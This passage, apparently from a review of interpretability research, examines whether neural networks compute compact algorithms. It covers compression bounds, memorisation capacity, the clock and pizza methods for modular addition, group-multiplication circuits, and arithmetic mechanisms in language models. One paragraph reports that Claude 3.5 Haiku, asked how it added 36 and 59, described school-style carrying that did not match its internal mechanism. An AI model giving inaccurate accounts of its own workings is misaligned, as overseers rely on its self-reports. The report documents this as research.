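They tested the connection on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, by finding the coarsest rounding at each stage of training that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Stages with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). However, a rise of 0.5 is large, since it typically lowers the probability a model gives to the correct next token by about 40 per cent. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to settings the researchers chose, and the true values for models of this size are unknown. And because the learning rate changed as each model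 read more text, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations for why later stages were harder to round.

### Reproducing the behaviour with fewer numbers

Other methods discard the original weights and try to reproduce only the network's behaviour. In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student may compute its answers differently, so a successful distillation shows that a smaller network can behave similarly but doesn't explain how the teacher works.

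A second approach limits the directions in which training can move the weights. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, z a short list of d numbers, and P a fixed random matrix that turns z into a change to every weight:

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

One way to measure how far training can be compressed is to restrict a network's weights to θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d numbers. Training adjusts only z, and the smallest d that still gives good performance is the intrinsic dimension of the task. A short program can regenerate P, so P adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result in which 200 numbers were enough to adapt a language model with 335 million weights to a new task, at 90 per cent of the performance of ordinary training. At 16 bits each, those numbers take 400 bytes. But they describe only the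 change from θ₀, which already contained everything the model had learned from its original training. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how this figure relates to the complexity of the whole model.

Lotfi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used a similar restriction to make the Occam bound informative, which requires a description much shorter than the full list of weights. Their method, SubLoRA, shortens the description in two ways. First, training learns two thin matrices and adds their product to the original matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, for example, the thin matrices can have 8,000 entries between them, compared with a million in the full matrix. Second, a random matrix like P generates those entries from an even shorter list. Stronger compression shortens the description but worsens the fit to the training text, so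 the researchers searched for the best balance.

The result was the first informative bound of this kind for large language models. It applies to a model trained to be compressible, not to an ordinary model compressed after training. The bound also treats each document as one data point. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts each token instead. Since a document may contain thousands of tokens, this gives far more data points, which allows the bound to stay informative with longer descriptions and larger models.

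Prequential coding measures how much a network learns by encoding its data during training. Yang and colleagues use this method in their exchange between Alice and Bob, where Alice sends only corrections to Bob's predictions. Finzi and colleagues give a quick estimate of the amount learned, which is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If a network's loss averages 5 bits per token over its first million tokens and settles at 3, the network has absorbed about 2 million bits of structure, and the other 3 million bits are noise relative to this network.

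To rebuild the network this way, Bob needs the training data, including the noise. *Requential Coding* (2026) avoids most of the bits needed to send that data. Bob's network, the student, generates a list of candidate texts using random numbers that Alice can reproduce. Alice uses a stronger network, the teacher, to choose one. She sends Bob only its position in the list, and he trains the student on that text. Sending the position of the eighth candidate takes about 3 bits. When the student already predicts much as the teacher does, Alice usually chooses one of the first candidates, which takes almost no bits to send.

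The paper reports the tightest bounds so far for language models whose size suits their computing budget, and the bounds improve as the models grow. These bounds are tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy, so the code is presumably shorter than 4 bits per weight. But Bob ends up with another set of matrices and knows no more than before about the procedure they carry out.

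### How much a weight can hold

All of these methods give upper limits, since a better method might find a shorter description. Morris and colleagues' main experiment gives a lower limit for one kind of network. They trained small language models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, and there is no pattern to learn. They measured the amount memorised as the length of the data minus its length when encoded with the help of the trained model.

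As the researchers added data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits held no data.

One trained network with 6.86 million weights memorised 25.1 million bits of random data. No description of its behaviour could be much shorter than that, because a much shorter one would compress the data, and random data can almost never be compressed much. The weights took up about 110 million bits, so no method could shrink the network more than about 4.4 times without losing some of the data.

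The number of bits a trained network stores per weight depends heavily on the task. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight when training presented each fact 1,000 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits lost none of this knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per weight. A 4-bit weight could in principle hold all 2 bits, so ordinary rounding wastes much of the space. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained networks on random labels and measured about 0.8 bits per weight. This is the amount the networks held at the end of training, not the most they held at any point.

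When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. When trained on more text, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns. The lower limit for networks full of random data therefore doesn't apply to ordinary language models.

### A preference for simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured the complexity of functions instead of weights. It studied yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so a 128-bit table describes it completely. The ten-layer networks that computed these functions had more than 10,000 weights.

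The researchers gave a network random weights 100 million times, listed its 128 answers each time, and estimated how far the list would compress. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, but the number of possible functions doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects cancelled. The networks therefore produced simple and complex functions about equally often, whereas nearly all functions chosen at random would be complex.

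They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set, and most do no better than guessing on the rest. Networks with the strong preference for simplicity did well when the correct function was simple. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened the preference, and those networks did much worse on simple functions. Both kinds did badly on very complex functions. Experiments with two standard small-image datasets showed a similar pattern.

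This supports Bushnaq's argument from generalisation better than the compression of weights does, because it shows that networks prefer functions with descriptions much shorter than those of their weights. But the preference helps only if the task is simple. Predicting all kinds of text may require a function that is long in absolute terms, and Mingard and colleagues think that recent language models probably also depend heavily on other biases from the training method.

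### The remaining description in pages

Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion weights. The table shows how many pages its weights would fill if printed, at 8 bits per character and 3,000 characters per page.

| Bits per weight | Size | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 GB | 10.7 million |
| 16 | 16 GB | 5.3 million |
| 4 | 4 GB | 1.3 million |
| 2 | 2 GB | 670,000 |

Two bits per weight is near the lowest precision at which a rounded model keeps much of its usefulness. At that precision, the model would fill about 2,200 books of 300 pages, all in unreadable code. The same content in English prose would be several times longer, because prose carries much less information per character.

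Going from 16 bits per weight to 2 divides the length by eight, whatever the size of the network. Seiller's condition for a succinct algorithm excludes savings by a fixed factor like this one. If the standard were the square root of the original length, the 16-bit version of this model would need a description of about 360,000 bits, or 15 pages.

Compression shows that a network's exact weights are not the shortest account of its behaviour, and it is also evidence of regularity. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) adapts a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a pattern in data is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. A network with rounded weights that still predicts the original's behaviour meets this standard.

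The regularity that makes a network compressible need not be a procedure, though. Freeborn argues that deep networks often rely on many pieces of local knowledge, and less often on a few general principles. A network of ReLU units, for example, divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. If neighbouring formulas were similar, a compressor could save a lot of space by storing only the differences, even if no shorter procedure covered all the regions.

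A failure to compress would be equally hard to interpret, because a short description can be as hard to find as the key to a good cipher. The 670,000 pages could contain a very large store of facts and a short procedure that no current method detects. None of these measurements separates the procedure from the facts. To do that, researchers have to work out what the weights compute, which they have so far done most completely in very small networks.

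## Small networks whose algorithms have been recovered

The best-known network with a recovered algorithm performs modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from 0 at 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

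The transformer had one attention layer, one layer of 512 ReLU units and about 227,000 weights in total. Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the trained network answered almost all the rest correctly. It learned its method without being given one, and the method the researchers found in it isn't the one most people would use.

### Addition as rotation

If we space the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, each is about 3.19 degrees from the next. Then 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Their angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. A full turn is 113 steps, so adding the angles gives the sum of the numbers modulo 113.

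The network uses several such circles. On a circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. If w stands for 2πk/113, the network handles each frequency in three steps:

1. The first matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and ReLU layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
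3. The last matrices give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

The network then adds the scores from all its frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, because it makes a + b − c a whole number of turns, where the cosine is at its maximum.

Only the second step needs a nonlinear operation, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. In the third step, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as weights. Attention can compute some of the second step's products, and two of the network's four attention heads (separate copies of the attention operation) did roughly this. The other two made the signals stronger.

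A single circle would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect, but the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), only about 0.0015 below the right one, so a tiny error could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows what they contribute for 100 + 50 if all five have equal weight.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
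|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, the answer 45 almost ties with 37, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113 of a turn. At frequency 35, the same eight steps end up almost on the opposite side of the circle. No wrong answer does well at all five frequencies. The best ones are 53 and 21, which are both 16 away from 37, and they lose by 2.41. That margin is about 1,560 times the margin from one frequency. (The real network gives its frequencies somewhat different weights.)

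### How well the account fits the network

Of the 56 distinct frequencies for numbers up to 112, the network's first matrix had an appreciable component at only six, and the later layers made significant use of five. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, reproduced almost all of the map from the ReLU units to the outputs. Along each direction, the predicted function of a + b explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in the ReLU layer's activity.

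Nanda and colleagues also changed the network to test whether the five frequencies mattered. Removing them left the network no better than guessing, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70 per cent. When they replaced the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which explained 95 per cent of the variation in the originals, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So most of what the algorithm leaves out is noise that slightly harms the network's performance.

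Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the particular frequencies varied.

The explanation is also short when we count the map that connects it to the network. Reading the algorithm's values off the ReLU layer takes ten lists of 512 numbers, a total of 5,120, which is about 2 per cent of the number of weights. However, the explanation describes the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs without showing how the layer turns one into the other.

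### A memorised table gives way to the algorithm

The network did not use this method from the start. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it had memorised them but still did poorly on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues followed the change by measuring the loss in two ways, with only the five frequencies and with everything except them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network came to rely on the five frequencies even for pairs it had memorised, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. The memorised solution then faded, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, says that researchers have demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism most completely for grokking.

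The training method included weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and the networks never generalised without it or some similar pressure. The survey describes a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising mechanism competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights. They correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that already generalises goes back to memorising when it trains further on too few examples. This fits the idea that a general rule is simpler than a long list of answers, but weight decay penalises large weights, which isn't the same as penalising long descriptions.

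### The clock and the pizza

Attention let this network multiply. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59. In some of these transformers, they held the attention constant, so the ReLU layer was the only nonlinear step. These networks also placed the numbers on circles but used the circles differently. Zhong and colleagues call the earlier network's method the "clock" and this one the "pizza".

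On a clock face, the pizza method adds two hours by first finding the point halfway between their positions on the rim. The sums 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4 on a clock, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The sum 10 + 6 also makes 4, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Every pair that makes 4 has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8, so the network can find the sum by identifying which line the midpoint is on. It has to treat the two ends of the line alike, which requires an absolute value instead of a multiplication. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value.

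The method breaks down for hours on opposite sides of the face. The sum 5 + 11 makes 4 and 1 + 7 makes 8, but both midpoints are at the centre. The pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. The two methods therefore give the same answers but produce different scores. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

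That circle alone gave the right answer 33 per cent of the time, and three circles together gave it 91 per cent. The network had three more circles that worked best for the pairs the first three handled worst, and with all six the network was always right.

When the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

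The recovered methods don't cover every network that learned the task with perfect accuracy. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work. Their cut-off for a clean circle was strict, so some of the other networks may have used arrangements close to a circle.

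Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends on how much detail we want. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the clock as adding angles, which requires multiplying parts of the inputs together, and the pizza as adding the two points as vectors. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In its usual form, this theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

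The frequencies play a similar role. In our example, frequency 14 narrows the answer to numbers about eight apart, such as 29, 37 and 45, while frequency 35 narrows it to numbers about three apart. Only 37 fits all five frequencies well. So the clock and the pizza may be two versions of a more general algorithm, like the two versions of Euclid's method.

### A layer that approximates an integral

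Nanda and colleagues had not explained how the ReLU layer works, and Zhong and colleagues had checked its output by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, do not consider such a check an explanation, because it only lists the layer's output for each input. They set out to explain how the layer works in pizza networks.

The midpoint of a and b has an angle of w(a + b)/2, or half a turn more, and the score depends on w(a + b). The layer therefore has to double the angle. Each unit receives a wave that it shifts by its own fixed amount φ, called its phase, and the ReLU removes the negative half of the wave. The unit's output weights form another wave, shifted by 2φ. If there were a unit for every possible phase, their combined output would be an integral that has an exact solution:

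∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, the right-hand side is the score the network needs, up to a constant.

A real layer has a limited number of units, so it can only approximate the integral. It adds up rectangles, the way students learn to estimate the area under a curve. Each unit supplies one rectangle, and the unit's phase sets the rectangle's position while its weights set the width. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the phases were spread fairly evenly, and the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. They report that the results also hold for another 150 networks.

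The integral also makes the layer quicker to check. Testing every input requires running the layer on all 3,481 pairs. Yip and colleagues instead used the layer's weights to calculate an upper limit on its error, in time proportional to the number of weights. They count such a limit as informative if it is smaller than the quantity the layer computes, which is a lenient standard. Still, the result shows that one formula and a list of phases and widths can replace a step that had looked like many separate units.

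### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where any combination can be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that small networks learn all finite groups by the same general method, and that the rotation method is a special case of it.

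Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. On this account, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. For the right answer, the final product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace (the sum of the entries on the diagonal). For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock's score.

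Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this method in networks of two designs that had learned seven groups. In a network that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, two sets of matrices accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Replacing the relevant activations with the predicted matrix entries reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed. They found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is the number 1 or −1. Instead, they found units that each test one fact about the result, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5.

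A unit can run this test by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Its input is the value of the place where the first rearrangement puts object 1, minus the value of the place whose object the second rearrangement moves to place 5. The input is zero exactly when these are the same place, which means that object 1 ends up in place 5. Twenty-five such tests are enough to identify any rearrangement. Stander and colleagues call these units coset circuits because the sets of rearrangements that a unit treats alike are called cosets.

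Stander and colleagues tested 128 networks to see whether their units detect when two halves of the input cancel. Reversing the sign of one half reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both had no effect, since the halves still cancelled. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss. This makes sense if the units detect cancellation, because a ReLU outputs zero for any negative mismatch. The researchers saw no reason to expect a lower loss if the network multiplied matrices.

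Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described real properties of single units but had missed how the units work together. In their account, a typical network for five objects uses five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. Each rearrangement of the objects has a matrix that shuffles these vectors, and these are the matrices Chughtai and colleagues noticed. A unit responds the same way to every rearrangement that sends its vector to the same position, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues noticed. The network has at least one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors, and together these units produce the answer.

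This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the set learned less often needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 pairs instead of 25.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. An explanation can therefore pass several sensible causal tests and still be wrong about how the parts work together.

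### Scoring explanations by the proofs they allow

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a stricter method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Its premise is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. An explanation scores well if it leads to a short proof of a high minimum accuracy. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, and that it works for explanations from any source.

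Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.9 per cent. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied whichever received the most. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees. The table shows some of them, with length measured in arithmetic operations.

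| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Try only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the attention rule to group similar cases | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention matrix | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Also estimate the resulting error more cheaply | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

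The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It works because a network of this design that answers certain simpler sequences correctly must also answer mixtures of them correctly. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be better for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, so the score reflects how faithful an explanation is.

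The last column gives the number of values that would still have to be measured to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. The network has only about 8,300 weights, and even the proofs that use the explanation most fully leave about half that many values. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is short, but the part of it that the researchers could turn into a proof is much less compact. Most of these remaining values probably come from the copying step, a 64-by-64 table that the researchers could not simplify.

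A bigger obstacle is noise with no known structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simple one. If we replace them with the simple versions, the small errors combine, and a proof has to hold even if they combine in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100. In these networks, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became worthless.

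Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a network could follow a short algorithm even though no short proof shows that it does. They suggest that future work might settle for estimating the typical error.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The coset explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0 per cent for any network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Many of these lacked some of the necessary pairs of vectors or combined them irregularly, so the failed proofs had revealed real gaps in the explanation.

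A good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad one is only weak evidence against it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset proof may have been harsher than necessary.

### Tasks with a known short solution

These networks show that gradient descent can find algorithms that have short descriptions and that people can recover and understand. Some of the algorithms were unfamiliar. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the matrix method, and Zhong and colleagues had not seen the pizza method before finding it in a network.

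Researchers chose these tasks because they have short solutions. The rule "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" completely defines addition modulo 113. Any network that always gets it right computes a function with a very short description, whatever its weights look like. The only open question was whether the network's internal steps would also be simple. Nobody knows whether the function a language model computes to predict text has a description much shorter than the model's weights.

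The tasks also require almost no stored facts. A network with a general method for adding doesn't need to store anything about particular pairs of numbers, so success with modular addition is little evidence against Lillicrap and Kording's argument.

The conditions for finding the algorithm were also unusually good. Stander and colleagues note that they could try every possible input, that the networks were small, and that mathematicians had already studied the task in depth and developed the right tools for it. The team still found the work difficult, and Wu and colleagues later found its explanation incomplete. If these advantages are necessary, researchers may be unable to recover the algorithms of larger networks, even if those algorithms exist and are compact.

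A much larger network can also use a short method, at least for arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion weights that uses one mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

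## Algorithms, heuristics and unexplained remainder in language models

A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text. Sums are scattered through its training data, and nobody arranges that data to favour a compact procedure. Arithmetic is therefore a useful test of whether such procedures also occur outside networks trained on a single mathematical task. Three teams have examined the internals of language models during addition, and each described the method differently.

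Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Researchers usually call the hidden units of the feed-forward step neurons. Both steps read from a running list of numbers at each position in the text, called the residual stream, and add their results to it.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", where each operand and the answer is a single token.

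To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran a model on "226 − 68 =", replaced one part's activations with those from "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's output shifted from 158 towards 38. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer.

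Only about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of those layers were necessary, and most responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of those answers. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. Each rule is compatible with many answers, but several rules each slightly raise the score of the right one. For each operation, an automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons to such a rule.

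The researchers then switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on the problems covered by the rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

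Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. They acknowledge that they themselves chose the categories of heuristics, and that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

### Addition by rotation

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports tests of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correctly. The paper concludes that all three use a form of the clock method that small networks use for modular addition.

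In their account, a model represents a number by its size and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. This takes nine values, one for the size and two for each circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the arrangement a generalised helix. The table shows how the circles work for 36 + 59, with positions given as fractions of a turn.

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
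|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | The answer ends in 95 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | The answer ends in 5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The answer is odd |

95 and 195 have the same positions on the circles, but the value for size distinguishes them. As in modular addition, the extra circles make small errors less harmful, because 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100 but on opposite sides of the circle of 2.

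In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

The researchers tested the helix by giving GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number and then inserting activations for the right one. At the best layer, the model's real activations raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

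The account has gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out exactly how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways. The helix for the sum had less effect on Llama's answers than on the other two models' answers.

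### A rough estimate and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and establishes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

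The part of the model that handles adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 also becomes active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. But when the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the algorithm it runs.

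### Rules, tables and algorithms

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The first two studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the heuristics and the helix describe the same weights. Suppose a neuron receives a wave that repeats every 10 numbers and peaks when the answer ends in 5. If the neuron passes on only the top of the wave, it follows the rule "the answer ends in 5". So a rule found by studying a single neuron can be part of a rotation. Claude's two paths also resemble parts of the helix, since the size and the circle of 100 give a rough answer and the circle of 10 gives the last digit.

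Researchers still disagree about whether a common formula organises the rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most common periods in GPT-J's important neurons were the same 2, 5, 10 and 100. They modelled the input to each of 4,587 neurons, 1 per cent of the total, as a combination of waves with those periods. The modelled inputs gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real ones. Nikankin and colleagues accept, based on earlier work on a model trained further on arithmetic, that models use periodic features, but think these are only part of a more complicated mechanism. The shortfall of about 25 per cent is consistent with their view.

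A set of narrow rules can be an algorithm in Seiller's sense even without a common formula. "Find every rule that applies, add up the scores these rules give each answer, and choose the answer with the highest total" is a short procedure that uses a long list of data. The networks that classified film reviews had the same form. Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" more narrowly, for a procedure that works on every input, such as column addition.

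A better way to tell a procedure from a table is by how much its length grows with the range of inputs. A table of sums has 10,000 entries for numbers below 100 and a million for numbers below 1,000. The last-digit path needs only 100 pairs of digits in both cases. But the estimate has to become more precise, because it must always fall within 5 of the answer, which is an error of 2.5 per cent for sums near 200 and 0.25 per cent for sums near 2,000. Claude's method is therefore much more compact than a table, but unlike column addition, it would eventually fail on large numbers.

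By our estimate, the helix account is much shorter than the weights it describes but longer than a table of GPT-J's answers. It models each neuron's input with 27 numbers instead of 4,096 incoming weights, which makes about 124,000 numbers instead of 19 million for all 4,587 neurons. At 16 bits each, the 124,000 numbers take about 2 million bits, while a table of answers to all 10,000 sums would take about 80,000. The account is still useful because, unlike the table, it describes the steps of the computation.

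### How researchers build attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues did not describe Claude in terms of its neurons. Anthropic (2023) had argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction across many neurons, and that these directions overlap.

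Researchers responded by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They call these directions features and hope that each stands for one concept. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing*, from an online journal that publishes Anthropic's research, extends the idea from describing activations to tracing computations:

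1. Train a dictionary of features, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Substitute the dictionary for the feed-forward layers. The result is a replacement model.
3. Run the original model on a single prompt. Hold its attention patterns fixed, and add an error term wherever the dictionary's output differs from the original's.
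4. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects every later feature and the final answer. These effects form an attribution graph.
5. Remove the weak connections, group similar features, and name the groups by looking at text that activates them.

With the error terms, the replacement reproduces the original's answer exactly, however good or bad the dictionary is. Even a dictionary with no features would give an exact match, because the error terms would contain the entire output. The size and influence of the error terms therefore matter more than the match. Without the error terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

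The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moved between words but not why it moved. Each graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are mostly the successes.

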